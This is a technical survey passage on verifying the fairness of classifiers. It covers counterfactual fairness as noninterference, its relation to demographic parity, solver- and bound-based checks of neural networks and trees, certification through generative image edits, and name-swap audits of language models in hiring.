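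A structural equation specifies how to compute one variable from others, so it can be written as code. Teuber and Beckert run this code before the classifier. The combined program takes a group g as its secret input and a background b as its visible input, computes the features h(g, b), and returns the decision f(g, h(g, b)).

They proved that, for yes-or-no decisions, the classifier is counterfactually fair exactly when the combined program satisfies noninterference for every background that can occur. This is because a deterministic classifier's actual decision follows from the person's group and features. The decision's probability in the definition is therefore 0 or 1, so the hypothetical decision must match it for every background consistent with the person's data. Any tool that can prove noninterference for program code can therefore prove counterfactual fairness, relative to the causal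 model.

An example from car insurance shows how much the added equations matter. Teuber and Beckert adapted it from a case by Kusner and colleagues about people who drive red cars. The company wants to charge aggressive drivers more but can observe only their gender, coded as 0 or 1, and the power of their engine:

```
engine    := 3 * gender + 8 * aggression
accidents := 20 * aggression
```

One rule raises the premium when engine power exceeds a cut-off. It never reads gender, so it passes the ordinary two-run check. But drivers with gender 1 have more powerful engines at the same level of aggression, and some of them pay more only for that reason. The other rule in effect subtracts 3 · gender from engine power before applying a cut-off. It fails the ordinary check, but the adjusted power depends only on aggression, so Teuber and Beckert found the rule counterfactually fair.

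Fairness spread, their measure of unequal treatment, applies to the combined program as well. With approval as 1 and refusal as 0, it becomes

S = Σ_b Pr[b] · max over g and g′ of ( f(g, h(g, b)) − f(g′, h(g′, b)) ).

S is 0 exactly when the classifier is counterfactually fair. With two groups, S is the probability that a random person would have received a different decision in the other group. With more groups, it is an upper bound on the probability that the decision would have been different in some other group. For the insurance rule without gender, S is 0.36. This is close to the 0.375 expected from the equations, where 3 units of engine power correspond to three eighths of the range of aggression.

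The measure is also easy to compute. If all backgrounds are equally common, a tool can count the combinations of background and decision that occur for at least one group, divide that count by the number of backgrounds and subtract 1. Programs that count the solutions of logical formulas can find the count without running every case separately.

Teuber and Beckert used this method to compare the lender's rule, which requires a score of 6 from younger applicants and 8 from older ones, with a rule that ignores age. In their causal model, the credit score is the sum of income and a ranking of the applicant's postcode. Income is a random number from 0 to 9, independent of age. The postcode ranking is a random number from −3 to 3 for younger people and from −1 to 5 for older people. They stress that this is an illustration, not a claim about real applicants.

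| Fairness spread | Scores independent of age | Causal model | Causal model, influence of postcode accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that ignores age | 0 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Rule with a higher cut-off for older applicants | 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

The rule that ignores age is perfectly fair under independence, but under the causal model it is less fair than the rule that uses age. Older people live in better-ranked areas and score two points higher on average, and the age-based rule's higher cut-off for them offsets part of this advantage.

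The last column uses a path-specific version of counterfactual fairness, in which the group may influence the decision through some features but not others. The mathematics does not determine which influences are acceptable. A lender might argue, for example, that the postcode is relevant because the applicant's house serves as security for the loan. In that case, Teuber and Beckert make the postcode an additional visible input, so it keeps the same value when the group changes. Age can then no longer affect the score, and the rule that ignores age becomes fair again.

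### What one must assume about the background

A noninterference proof for the combined program relies on the structural equations and on the list of backgrounds that can occur. Fairness spread also requires the probability of each background. None of these is available from ordinary data, because nobody can observe the same person in two groups.

The lender's postcodes show how much can depend on this. Teuber and Beckert draw a person's postcode ranking as a young applicant and as an old one independently, so the same person may rank high in one case and low in the other. Suppose instead that each person's ranking is exactly two points higher as an old applicant than as a young one. Each applicant has only one age and one postcode, so both models predict the same data. But in the second model, a person reaches 6 as a young applicant exactly when they would reach 8 as an old one, so the spread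 of the rule with two cut-offs falls from 0.23 to 0.

Kusner and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They note that infinitely many sets of structural equations can fit the same data, and that even experiments on every variable cannot generally decide between them. They recommend treating the untested parts of a model as provisional conjectures, and describe three levels of assumptions:

- The classifier uses only observed features that the group does not affect. This requires the fewest assumptions, but such features are rare.
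- The modeller adds hidden causes based on knowledge of the subject.
- The modeller writes each feature as a formula plus an error term, and the classifier uses the error terms.

They tried this on data about 21,790 American law students, to predict first-year grades. They believed that race and sex had affected both earlier grades and admission test scores, so they could not use any observed features at the first level. At the second level they assumed a hidden variable called knowledge, and at the third they used error terms. The typical prediction error was 0.929 with knowledge and 0.918 with error terms, compared with 0.873 for a model that used all the features.

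Black and colleagues compared their matching with the knowledge model on the same data. For a classifier that predicted who would finish in the top half of the class, the causal model produced 811 flips against black applicants and the matching produced 835. Neither produced any in the other direction. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because when all flips go one way, their number equals the difference in acceptances, which any accurate matching would reproduce. The methods selected somewhat different people, with the matching tending to choose black applicants who had higher grades and test scores.

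### Does counterfactual fairness amount to demographic parity?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that the causal definition adds little to the simpler statistical one. In the first of two theorems, they prove that every counterfactually fair classifier satisfies demographic parity, provided the background is independent of the group. This also follows from Teuber and Beckert's Lemma 1, with the background in place of the features.

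The independence premise is essential. Suppose that membership of group A and living in the north share a common cause (a confounder), namely where a person's grandparents settled, and that belonging to the other group would not have changed anyone's district. Rule 1 is then counterfactually fair, despite its gap of 60 points. Rosenblatt and Witter defend the premise by arguing that the background is supposed to represent what is within a person's control, which should not depend on race or gender. That is a reason to want independence, but it doesn't show that a particular causal model has it.

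Their other theorem goes in the opposite direction and shows that any classifier that satisfies parity can be turned into a counterfactually fair one with the same outputs. The proof takes the classifier's own output as the background variable and defines a new classifier that returns this variable. Parity makes the variable independent of the group, and by construction it stays the same when the group changes. The theorem applies when Rosenblatt and Witter can choose the causal model, and they recognize that a classifier with parity can fail counterfactual fairness under a model someone else has specified.

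Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, rejects the equivalence. Silva, who co-wrote *Counterfactual Fairness*, accepts the first theorem for simple models without confounding, but not the second. Silva objects that a variable made up for a proof does not cause anything in the world.

Silva's counterexample has one feature with a bell-shaped distribution in each group. Each person has two potential values of this feature, one for each group, and these values have correlation ρ. The classifier subtracts the group's mean from the person's actual value and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result has the same distribution in both groups, so parity holds. Suppose both distributions have mean 0 and variance 1. If a person's actual value is x, their value in the other group has mean ρx and variance 1 − ρ². Switching groups therefore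 leaves everyone's output unchanged only if ρ = 1. We cannot determine ρ from data because we see only one of each person's two values.

Couplings make the disagreement easier to see. If the background is independent of the group, a causal model gives a coupling that pairs the members of A with their counterparts in B. Counterfactual fairness requires the same decision for both people in every pair of this coupling, while parity requires only that some coupling has this property. Rosenblatt and Witter's second theorem uses a coupling chosen after the classifier is known.

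Rule 2, which approves high scores in A and low scores in B, satisfies parity. If group membership does not affect credit scores, the rule is as far from counterfactual fairness as possible, because everyone would get the opposite decision in the other group. But suppose a person with score s would have had score 11 − s in the other group. This model is implausible, but it also fits the data, since all scores are equally common in both groups, and it makes Rule 2 counterfactually fair. The second theorem is correct that such a model can be constructed, but it gives no reason to think a classifier with parity is fair under a credible causal model.

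Kusner and colleagues had already rejected a condition on averages, which would require the overall approval rate to be the same whether everyone were assigned to one group or to the other. Without confounding, this condition is demographic parity. They objected that it would permit strong discrimination against half of the population as long as the other half was favoured equally strongly.

Rosenblatt and Witter also tested several methods on the law-school data. The method based on knowledge passed a statistical test for parity (p = 0.95). The method based on error terms clearly failed, although it was counterfactually fair under its own causal model. Its estimated error terms depended on race and sex, contrary to the model's assumption. Silva attributes such failures to incorrect models, not to the definition of counterfactual fairness. For an auditor, unequal rates can therefore reveal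 either a bad causal model or a classifier that is unfair under a good one. Equal rates are less informative, because the knowledge method and two simple methods for producing parity all passed the test but ranked the same individuals very differently.

Recent papers still disagree about whether counterfactual fairness and parity are equivalent. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) repeats the claim of equivalence as an established result. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves only that counterfactual fairness implies parity in a model of university admissions without confounding, so a statistical test that rejects parity also rejects counterfactual fairness in that model. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the two as different, and notes that a university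 could satisfy parity even if the only women it admitted were those who had faced fewer barriers.

*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) relates counterfactual fairness to demographic parity more precisely. It assumes that we can recover a hidden variable v from a person's group and features, and that the remaining influences are noise, such as a noisy neighbour who disturbs someone's homework. To construct the hypothetical world, the method keeps v but draws new noise. Under these assumptions, counterfactual fairness is demographic parity among people with the same v. If v is independent of the group, this implies parity in the whole population, but the converse does not hold. For example, with the credit score as v, Rule 2 gives the groups equal rates overall but opposite decisions at every score.

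Álvarez (2026) points out in *Implementing Causal Perception* that people who apply the same fairness criterion may reach different verdicts if they have different causal models. For example, someone who believes that age has no effect on credit scores will see the higher cut-off for older applicants as discrimination, while someone who believes that being older adds exactly two points to everyone's score will see it as a correction.

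## Checking trained networks on tabular data

A neural network is a program that multiplies, adds and compares numbers, so self-composition applies to it as it does to ordinary code. Tabular data are the simplest case because each person is a row of named features, such as age, income and occupation, and the protected attribute is one column. A verifier can change that column while holding the others fixed.

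### Two copies of a network

Kim, Wang and Wang (2024), in *FairQuant*, use a small hiring network as an example. Its inputs are an interview score s from 1 to 5, gender g (0 for women, 1 for men) and years of experience e from 0 to 5. It has two hidden units, h1 and h2:

```
h1     = max(0,  2.0*s + 0.5*g + 1.2*e)
h2     = max(0, -0.2*s + 0.7*g + 0.4*e)
output = 0.2*h1 - h2
```

The applicant gets the job if the output is above 0. The function max(0, v), called a ReLU (rectified linear unit), leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0.

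To check whether gender can change the decision, we make a second copy of the network with its own variables. Both copies receive the same s and e, but one has g = 0 and the other g = 1. We use a solver to search for values of s and e that make one output positive and the other not. One solution is s = 1 and e = 3, where a woman's output is 0.12 and a man's is −0.48. If the solver instead proves that no such values exist, the network satisfies noninterference for every input in the domain.

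Apart from the ReLUs, everything in this query is linear. Mixed-integer solvers accept linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, and Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*, use one extra variable z, equal to 0 or 1, to express each ReLU in this form. In the woman's copy, the number that enters the ReLU of h2 is −0.2s + 0.4e, which lies between −1 and 1.8. The constraints are:

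```
h2 - n = -0.2*s + 0.4*e
0 <= h2 <= 1.8*(1 - z)
0 <= n  <= 1.0*z
z is 0 or 1
```

If z is 0, then n must be 0, so h2 equals −0.2s + 0.4e, which is possible only if that expression is not negative. If z is 1, then h2 must be 0, which is possible only if the expression is not positive. Either way, h2 has the value that the ReLU would give it. In the man's copy, the first line has an extra 0.7 on the right-hand side, and the limits 1.8 and 1.0 become 2.5 and 0.3. The unit h1 needs no z because its input is always positive.

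The solver must find a consistent setting of all the z variables or rule out every setting. With 50 undetermined units in each copy, there are 2¹⁰⁰ settings, although solvers can usually discard most of them in large batches. The hiring network is small enough to check by hand. Six of the 30 combinations of score and experience violate noninterference: a score of 1 with up to three years of experience, and a score of 2 with four or five years. In all six, the network hires the woman but not the man.

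### Bounds instead of exact search

Many tools avoid part of this search by computing an interval guaranteed to contain the output for every input in some region. This method is sound, because it never certifies a network that has a violation in that region, but incomplete, because the interval may be too wide to show whether a violation exists.

In the hiring network, h1 lies between 2 and 16 for women and h2 lies between 0 and 1.8, so the output must lie between 0.2 · 2 − 1.8 = −1.4 and 0.2 · 16 − 0 = 3.2. The lowest output any woman can get is −0.2. The bound of −1.4 is lower because it combines the lowest h1, which requires no experience, with the highest h2, which requires five years.

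FairQuant, Kim and colleagues' tool, reduces this error by keeping the bounds as formulas in s and e for as long as possible. Its intervals are −0.2 to 2.64 for women and −0.8 to 2.37 for men. Both contain 0, which leaves the question open, so FairQuant splits the region in two. For scores of 4 and 5, the intervals are 1.49 to 2.65 for women and 1.0 to 2.36 for men. Both are above 0, so everyone with these scores gets the job, which settles 12 of the 30 combinations. A further split settles the six combinations with a score of 3.

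FairQuant bounds the two copies separately and certifies a region only if both intervals lie on the same side of 0. It therefore cannot certify a region in which some applicants get the job and others don't, even if the network gives gender no weight. Splitting makes these regions smaller, but if the features are continuous, some always remain around the cut-off.

### Why a whole domain is harder than one point

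Most research on verifying neural networks concerns robustness, the condition that small changes to one input leave the classifier's answer unchanged. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual competition from 2021 to 2024. A robustness check needs one copy of the network and covers a tiny region. Most ReLUs receive only positive or only negative numbers there, so the verifier does not have to search over them.

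Unlike a robustness check, which covers a region around a given input, a noninterference check lets the unprotected features range over the whole domain. Many more ReLUs can therefore be either active or inactive, and each appears twice because the check compares two runs. Enlarging the robustness region to the whole domain doesn't help, because that check would pass only if everyone got the same decision.

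Kim and colleagues also joined two copies of a network into a single network and ran α,β-CROWN on it, which found violations within seconds. But a tool of this kind stops at its first violation and classifies the network as unfair, so a developer learns nothing about the rest of the domain.

### Searching for violations

*Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) applied the two-copy query to 25 existing networks, 16 of them from the data-science website Kaggle. The networks have between 10 and 318 neurons and use three standard datasets. Adult Census is used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, German Credit to predict whether a borrower is a good risk, and Bank Marketing to predict whether a client will subscribe to a term deposit.

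Biswas and Rajan used Z3, a solver for logical formulas that contain arithmetic. Given the plain query and 30 hours per network, Z3 settled only one of the 25 networks. Their tool Fairify first divides the domain into boxes. In each box, it looks for hidden units whose input can never be positive, deletes them because they always output 0 there, and sends the smaller network to Z3. With 30 minutes per network, Fairify settled 19 of the 25 and found a violation in each of the 19.

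One violating pair is enough for such a verdict, so it is little evidence of how widespread the problem is. For eleven of the twelve Adult networks, Fairify settled less than 1% of the boxes. A German Credit network with 24 neurons came closest to passing, with 199 of its 201 boxes certified and violations in the other two. If Z3 runs out of time on a box, Fairify also deletes units that stayed inactive in 1,000 simulated runs, even though other inputs might activate them. A certificate for that box then applies only to the reduced network, so the developer would have to use that network instead of the original to rely on the certificate.

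HyFair, a tool by Akash and colleagues, uses the mixed-integer encoding instead of Z3. They compared it with Fairify on 20 of the same networks. On AC2, an Adult network with 100 hidden units, HyFair found an average of 18.6 violating cases before time ran out, and Fairify found 0.6. These counts include only the cases each solver found, so they do not estimate how many people the network treats differently. Akash and colleagues observed that Z3 tends to return cases close to one another, while the mixed-integer solver returns cases from different parts of the domain. The counts also may not cover quite the same cases, because HyFair's definition requires a score difference of more than 0.05, whereas Fairify's original definition requires different decisions.

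HyFair's certificates are less convincing than its violations. Akash and colleagues report that HyFair certified two Bank Marketing networks, BM4 and BM7, on which Fairify found violations in the same experiment. The tolerance of 0.05 might explain this for BM4, since a smaller difference in the score can still change a decision. It cannot explain BM7, where the scores in Fairify's cases fell in about five different intervals of width 0.05. That is impossible if no two of the scores differ by more than 0.05, so one of the two results for BM7 must be wrong.

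Akash and colleagues also propose k-discrimination, a measure of a violation's severity. They fix an applicant's unprotected features, run the network for every combination of protected attributes, and sort the scores into 20 intervals of width 0.05. The number of intervals that contain a score is k. AC2 has 90 combinations of protected attributes. In four hours, a random search that started from the solver's cases found 2,245 violating cases, of which about four reached the highest value, k = 19. In those cases, changing only the protected attributes can move the score across almost the entire scale from 0 to 1.

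The claim that scores never fall into more than k intervals is a (k + 1)-safety property, because refuting it takes k + 1 runs. Proving it takes k + 1 copies of the network, so HyFair tries to prove only the condition on two runs and uses random search for larger k.

### Certificates for one person at a time

A more limited check fixes the unprotected features of one real person. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) ran this check in *NNV3* for people in the Adult data, using two networks with 24 and 50 hidden units. Their tool computes a set that contains every output the network can produce from a set of inputs. When only the protected attribute could vary, it certified 89% of the tested people for the smaller network and 87% for the larger, in less than a second each. Tumlin and colleagues call this condition counterfactual fairness, but it involves no causal model and is noninterference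 for a single x.

If the attribute has only two values, running the network twice would check the same thing. The method is more useful when the other features may vary slightly too. When they could vary by up to 0.05, it certified 69% and 71% of people. At 0.10, it certified 22% and 27%, and the larger network took 99 seconds per person. Some of this decline is unavoidable, because anyone close enough to the cut-off has near neighbours on the other side of it, whatever their group.

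These percentages describe a sample of real people, unlike FairQuant's, which are shares of the input domain. But they give no guarantee for a new applicant, who needs a separate check.

### Building the guarantee into a network

A developer can train a network that is easy to check instead of checking a finished one. *SMiLE* (Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi, 2025) divides the network into a large part, which turns the features into a list of intermediate numbers, and a linear function, which turns those numbers into a score. Two much smaller networks set a lower and an upper limit for each intermediate number. If the large part produces a number outside its limits, the network replaces it with the nearest limit.

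A verifier can now ignore the large part and consider every combination of intermediate numbers within the limits. This makes the check much easier but sometimes rules out networks that have no violation. During training, a solver searches for a violating pair, and the training method adjusts the weights to remove it. Training ends successfully when the solver proves that no violating pair remains in the input domain.

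Francobaldi and colleagues reached this point for all their fairness models, which predicted reoffending, law-school admission and crime rates, with race as the protected attribute. For comparison, they trained networks with CertiFair, a 2023 method that penalizes violations across the whole domain during training but does not guarantee that none remain. Their own models were more accurate and generally changed their output less when race changed.

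The guarantee is tolerant. For the two yes-or-no tasks, it limits how much race can change the logit, a number that is 0 when the predicted probability is 50%. The limits were 0.2 to 1 for reoffending and 1 to 5 for law school. A change of 1 in the logit can raise a probability from 38% to 62%, and a change of 5 can raise it from 8% to 92%, so decisions can still flip, but not for anyone whose logit is further from 0 than the limit. A user could therefore flag the other cases for review, much as Francobaldi and colleagues use a robustness guarantee to flag possibly manipulated images.

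*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) presents ProF, a method for repairing a network that already has violations. ProF takes 100 people from the training data and bounds the values that the last hidden layer can take as each person's protected attribute varies. It retrains the network to narrow these bounds, then solves a mixed-integer problem to find a small change to the final layer that puts all outputs for the same person on the same side of the cut-off.

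The proof covers only those 100 people and the inputs similar to them. Ma and colleagues measured the effect on everyone else. Averaged over nine combinations of dataset and attribute, the share of people in the data whose decision depended on the attribute fell from 10.56% to 0.43%. Among random inputs it fell from 4.79% to 0.33%. Accuracy fell by about two percentage points. The worst individual cases can also get worse even when the average improves. When Akash and colleagues retrained AC2 on violating cases, their search found 1,244 cases, down from 2,245, but the highest k rose from 19 to 20.

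### Decision trees

Trees are much easier to check than networks. A decision tree asks a series of questions about single features, such as whether the score is above 7, and each path of answers ends in a leaf that holds a decision. Suppose a lender approves everyone with a score above 7, approves members of A with scores of 6 or 7, and refuses everyone else. The tree has four leaves:

| Leaf | Group | Scores | Decision |
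|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A or B | 8 to 10 | approve |
| 2 | A | 6 to 7 | approve |
| 3 | A | 1 to 5 | refuse |
| 4 | B | 1 to 7 | refuse |

A violation exists exactly when two leaves have different decisions, admit different groups and share some combination of unprotected features. Here only leaves 2 and 4 meet all three conditions, and the scores they share are 6 and 7. Comparing every pair of leaves finds all violations without approximation. A tree with 1,000 leaves has about 500,000 pairs, which a computer can compare quickly.

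Many practical models add up the outputs of hundreds of trees. The decision depends on which leaf the applicant reaches in every tree, and 100 trees with eight leaves each allow up to 8¹⁰⁰ combinations. A mixed-integer solver can represent each leaf with a 0–1 variable. The encoding is still exact because a tree's output is constant within each leaf, but the search takes exponential time in the worst case, as it does for networks.

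### What limits the size of a check

Kim and colleagues tested FairQuant on 32 networks and found violations in all of them. A selection of their results shows that the number of hidden units is a poor guide to how much of the domain the tool can settle:

| Data | Inputs | Hidden units | Certified | Proved to violate | Undecided | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compas | 6 | 10,000 | 97.6% | 2.4% | 0% | 101 s |
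| Bank Marketing | 16 | 300 | 87.0% | 0% | 13.0% | 71 s |
| German Credit | 20 | 124 | 99.8% | 0% | 0.2% | 1 s |
| German Credit | 20 | 100 | 42.2% | 0% | 57.8% | 32 s |
| Adult Census | 13 | 128 | 19.1% | 0% | 80.9% | 4 min |

The percentages are shares of the input domain. FairQuant counts a region under "proved to violate" only if every pair in it violates, so a network can have violations and still show zero there. FairQuant found more than 71,000 violating pairs for the Adult network in the table.

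The Compas network, which predicts reoffending, is by far the largest, but its domain is tiny. On another Compas network, Kim and colleagues count two violating pairs as 0.32% of the domain, which implies that the domain contains only 625 combinations of unprotected features. Running the network on every pair would show whether any violate the property, without a verification tool. The German Credit domain contains more than 435 trillion individuals.

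FairQuant splits any part of the domain at most 20 times in succession. With 19 unprotected features, that is about one split per feature, so the final regions can still contain very different people. The German network probably reaches 99.8% certified despite these coarse regions because it gives nearly everyone the same answer, which brings any network close to noninterference. Its accuracy is 69%, slightly below the 70% that calling everyone a good risk would achieve on this dataset.

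Larger computers remove only some of these limits. To compute bounds for small regions around given inputs, Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the weights of a network with 262,144 hidden units and 4,096 inputs between two processors, which halved the memory each one needed. Even checking robustness is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so complete methods may need exponential time in the worst case. A global condition on two copies of a network adds to the number of cases. The networks in NNV3's fairness experiments, published in 2026, still had only 24 and 50 hidden units.

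### Violations by people who could not exist

A solver may return a violating pair that no lender or employer would ever see. Biswas and Rajan take the range of each feature from the training data, such as 1 to 100 working hours per week in the Adult data. But the domain contains every combination of values within those ranges, including a 17-year-old with a doctorate. Changing the protected attribute can also create unrealistic people. The Adult data record whether a person is a husband or a wife, so if the solver changes only a husband's sex, it produces a combination that hardly ever occurs.

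The objection does not affect certificates, since a proof for the whole domain covers everyone who could exist. But nearly all the trained networks in these studies have violations somewhere, and a violation on an impossible pair of inputs doesn't show that the network would treat a real applicant differently.

One reply is to add constraints to the query. Fairify lets a developer restrict the check to a target group, such as people in sales who have at least a high-school education and work more than 50 hours a week. Solvers also accept linear constraints that connect features, for example that years of experience cannot exceed age minus 15. Such constraints exclude only the impossible inputs that somebody has thought of. Each one also reduces what the certificate covers, so a mistaken constraint leaves out real applicants.

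Another reply is to stay close to the data, as Tumlin and colleagues do by checking one recorded person at a time. At least one member of each pair then resembles a real person, but the other may still have an implausible combination of attributes, such as being both female and a husband.

Ma and colleagues' measurements show that random inputs can make a network look better or worse than it is for real people. In the Compas data, the original network's decision depended on age for 45% of the people but only 11% of random inputs. In the Bank Marketing data, the figures were 1% and 7%.

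Describing where violations occur also helps someone who knows the population judge them. HyFair trains a decision tree to separate severe cases from mild ones. For AC2, one resulting description covers people who work between 39 and 64 hours a week, are not living with a spouse, work in one of several common sectors and report no more than 11,000 in capital gains. Many real people fit that description, so nobody could dismiss these cases as impossible without a closer look.

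### Certified shares are not group rates

None of these results concerns group rates. A network that implements Rule 1, which decides by district, would pass every noninterference check described here even though its group rates differ by 60 points, and one that implements Rule 2 would fail even though its group rates are equal. Tumlin and colleagues list group fairness as future work.

A certified share could contribute to a bound on the gap in approval rates, but only together with information about the population. Let D be the share of group A whose decision would change if the network received B as their group and the same features. Replacing A with B in the network's input changes group A's approval rate by at most D. After that, the two groups differ only in their features, which can account for a gap of at most TV, the total variation distance between the groups' feature distributions.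 Therefore

| Pr[approve | A] − Pr[approve | B] | ≤ D + TV.

For the Compas network with 97.6% certified, D would be 2.4% if all 625 combinations were equally common in group A. FairQuant's percentages depend on that assumption, although Kim and colleagues note that users could supply realistic frequencies instead. A verifier that examines only the network cannot determine TV.

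## Checking models of images and text

A verifier can change one column of a table, but no single pixel of a photograph holds a person's sex, and a CV may reveal it through a first name, a pronoun or a women's rugby club. Before an auditor can compare two runs, someone has to construct the second input. Let T be an edit that turns an input x into its counterpart for another group, for example by replacing the name Greg with Emily. The two-run condition becomes

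f(x) = f(T(x)) for every input x that the check covers.

How informative a proof of this condition is depends on the edit T. A photograph or CV has no columns to separate the protected attribute from its proxies, as a table does, so the choice of T determines which features count as which. If T changes the name on a CV but leaves membership of a women's rugby club, a model that rejects members of women's clubs can pass. If T changes a person's apparent sex in a photograph and also changes something irrelevant, such as their smile, a model that doesn't respond to sex can fail.

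### Editing a photograph through a generative model

*Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations* (Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) makes the edit with Glow, a generative model, which is a network trained to produce realistic images. Glow has an encoder E that turns a photograph x into a list of numbers z = E(x), called its latent code, and a decoder D that turns the code back into exactly the same photograph. Moving the latent code in a suitable direction can make the person look older or paler, whereas adjusting single pixels rarely changes anything meaningful.

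To find the direction for an attribute, Peychev and colleagues take the average code of the photographs labelled with that attribute and subtract the average code of the others:

v = average of E(x) with the attribute − average of E(x) without it.

Alternatively, they train a linear classifier to recognize the attribute from the code, and use the direction perpendicular to its boundary. The counterparts of a photograph are then

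D(z + t · v) for all t from −ε to ε.

Their codes form a straight line segment, although the same photographs would form a complicated curve if we described them by their pixels.

A test needs only two points in latent space. *Latent Imitator* (2023) describes a tool that reflects each latent code across the boundary of a gender classifier and decodes both the original and the reflection into images. In one hour it ran a smile detector on about 50,000 test cases and found about 5,000 in which the prediction changed with gender. The detector favoured "smile" for female faces. A certificate is harder to obtain because it must cover every image on the segment between the two points.

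### How smoothing gives a guarantee

Exact solvers cannot handle networks of this size, so Peychev and colleagues build a model whose behaviour they can bound by sampling. After the encoder, a second network R turns the latent code into 512 numbers, and a classifier C turns those into a decision. They add random noise at both stages.

Centre smoothing shifts the code randomly along the direction v many times, applies R to each shifted code, and returns the centre of a small ball that contains at least half of the results. A single result can be unusual without moving this centre much. The method calculates a distance d₁ such that the centre moves by at most d₁ anywhere on the segment.

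Randomized smoothing deals with C. It adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to the 512 numbers, classifies many noisy copies, and returns the most common decision. Suppose that decision has probability p, which is more than one half. If we move the input by a distance d, the noise around the old and new positions still overlaps, so the decision's probability cannot fall below

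Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ ),

where Φ(u) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below u. This stays above one half as long as d is less than d₂ = σ · Φ⁻¹(p). With p = 0.99, the decision is safe within a distance of 2.33σ, but with p = 0.6 only within 0.25σ.

If d₁ < d₂, every photograph on the segment gets the same decision. Both distances come from random samples, so the certificate has a small probability of being wrong, at most the sum of the error probabilities allowed in the two steps. The user can set these as low as desired. The guarantee applies to the smoothed model, including its encoder, so a developer who wants to rely on it has to deploy that model.

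Peychev and colleagues trained R to keep its outputs close together along each segment. They tested the result on 312 photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, with a classifier that predicts whether the person is smiling. The table gives the share of photographs they could certify:

| Attribute varied | Ordinary training | Training with added edited photographs | Training for closeness |
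|---|---|---|---|
| Skin tone | 0.6% | 12.2% | 98.0% |
| Apparent age | 38.2% | 43.0% | 98.8% |
| Skin tone, age and hair colour together | 0.0% | 3.6% | 86.5% |

Accuracy was about 86% in every case. A certificate can fail because the bounds are too loose, even when there is no discrimination, so the low figures in the first column do not show that ordinary training produces discrimination against nearly everyone.

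### What the generator leaves out

The certified share depends on how one chooses the direction. Peychev and colleagues could certify 34% of photographs for skin tone after ordinary training when they used a direction perpendicular to a linear boundary and a different ε, compared with 0.6% with the earlier direction and ε. They leave the choice of generator, direction and ε to a "data regulator", so the regulator decides what the certificate means.

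*Distributionally Generative Augmentation for Fair Facial Attribute Classification* (2024) reports that when the training data are biased, moving along the learned direction also changes correlated attributes. For instance, if pale-skinned people smile more often in the training data, the edit for paler skin may add a smile, and a perfect smile detector would then fail the check.

Conversely, the segment may omit real counterparts. Peychev and colleagues acknowledge that people may see two photographs as differing only in skin tone even though one lies off the segment or the generator cannot produce it. They consider formal guarantees about the generator hard to obtain, so a certificate may not carry over to the real world. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023), which certifies other image changes through latent space, has the same limit. It requires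 a single latent direction for each kind of change and gives no guarantee for kinds it has not examined.

In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026) used an image-editing model to change the apparent sex of people in 720 CelebA photographs, then asked five annotators whether each edit was correct. They removed photographs with two or fewer positive votes, which left 230. A second panel of five judged that the edit had changed sex correctly in 96.5% of these and had preserved hair colour and smiles in 96.0%. However, the editing model tended to remove make-up from women. Rejecting every photograph where this happened would have excluded too many, so Jung, Yu and colleagues let make-up change along with sex, although they do not regard it as a sex characteristic.

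They then trained classifiers to recognize blond hair. An ordinary classifier changed its prediction on 10.3% of the edited photographs. One trained by the method of Peychev and colleagues did little better, at 9.7%, which suggests that stability under one generator's edits may not extend to another's. A classifier trained to treat each photograph and its edited version alike reduced the figure to 2.5%, but its equalized-odds gap on the original test photographs rose from 47 to 51 percentage points.

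Jung and colleagues attribute the wider gap to features such as hair length, which correlates with sex but which the edit for sex doesn't change. When they edited hair length instead, the classifier with the 2.5% figure changed 20.4% of its predictions, compared with 15.3% for the ordinary one. Training had made it less sensitive to the features changed by the edit for sex and more sensitive to a proxy. They also proved that, under their causal model of how photographs arise, the equalized-odds gap of a classifier that passes the two-run check is at most its greatest sensitivity to such proxies. A third classifier, which they trained to imitate an ordinary network's average response to both versions of a photograph, reduced the gap to 13 points, although 4.4% of its predictions still changed under the edit for sex.

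### Swapping names, pronouns and stated identities

Text is easier to edit than a photograph. An auditor can replace a name common in one group with one common in another, swap "he" and "she" and other gendered words, or change an explicit description such as "a 60-year-old white man". If the model answers yes or no, the auditor can compare the answers directly. Longer answers almost always differ in wording, so *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) requires similar behaviour on the task instead of identical text.

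Name swaps come from field experiments in which economists sent employers fictitious applications. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, repeated the design with fourteen language models in place of employers. They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the US and wrote four pairs of applications for each. The two applications in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively black one. Each model saw one application at a time and had to answer "yes" or "no" to inviting the applicant to a telephone interview. They also compared 48,048 pairs for gender on thirteen of the models.

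The table shows the gaps for four models in percentage points. Positive numbers favour white or male names.

| Model | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | −0.14 | +0.11 |

The gaps for GPT-5.4-mini are statistically indistinguishable from zero. None of the models released since 2024 significantly favoured white or male names. The largest gaps in the other direction were 3.01 points in favour of black names (Llama-3.1-8B) and 5.80 points in favour of women (Claude 3 Haiku). For comparison, a field experiment with 108 large American employers found a gap of 1.6 points in favour of white names.

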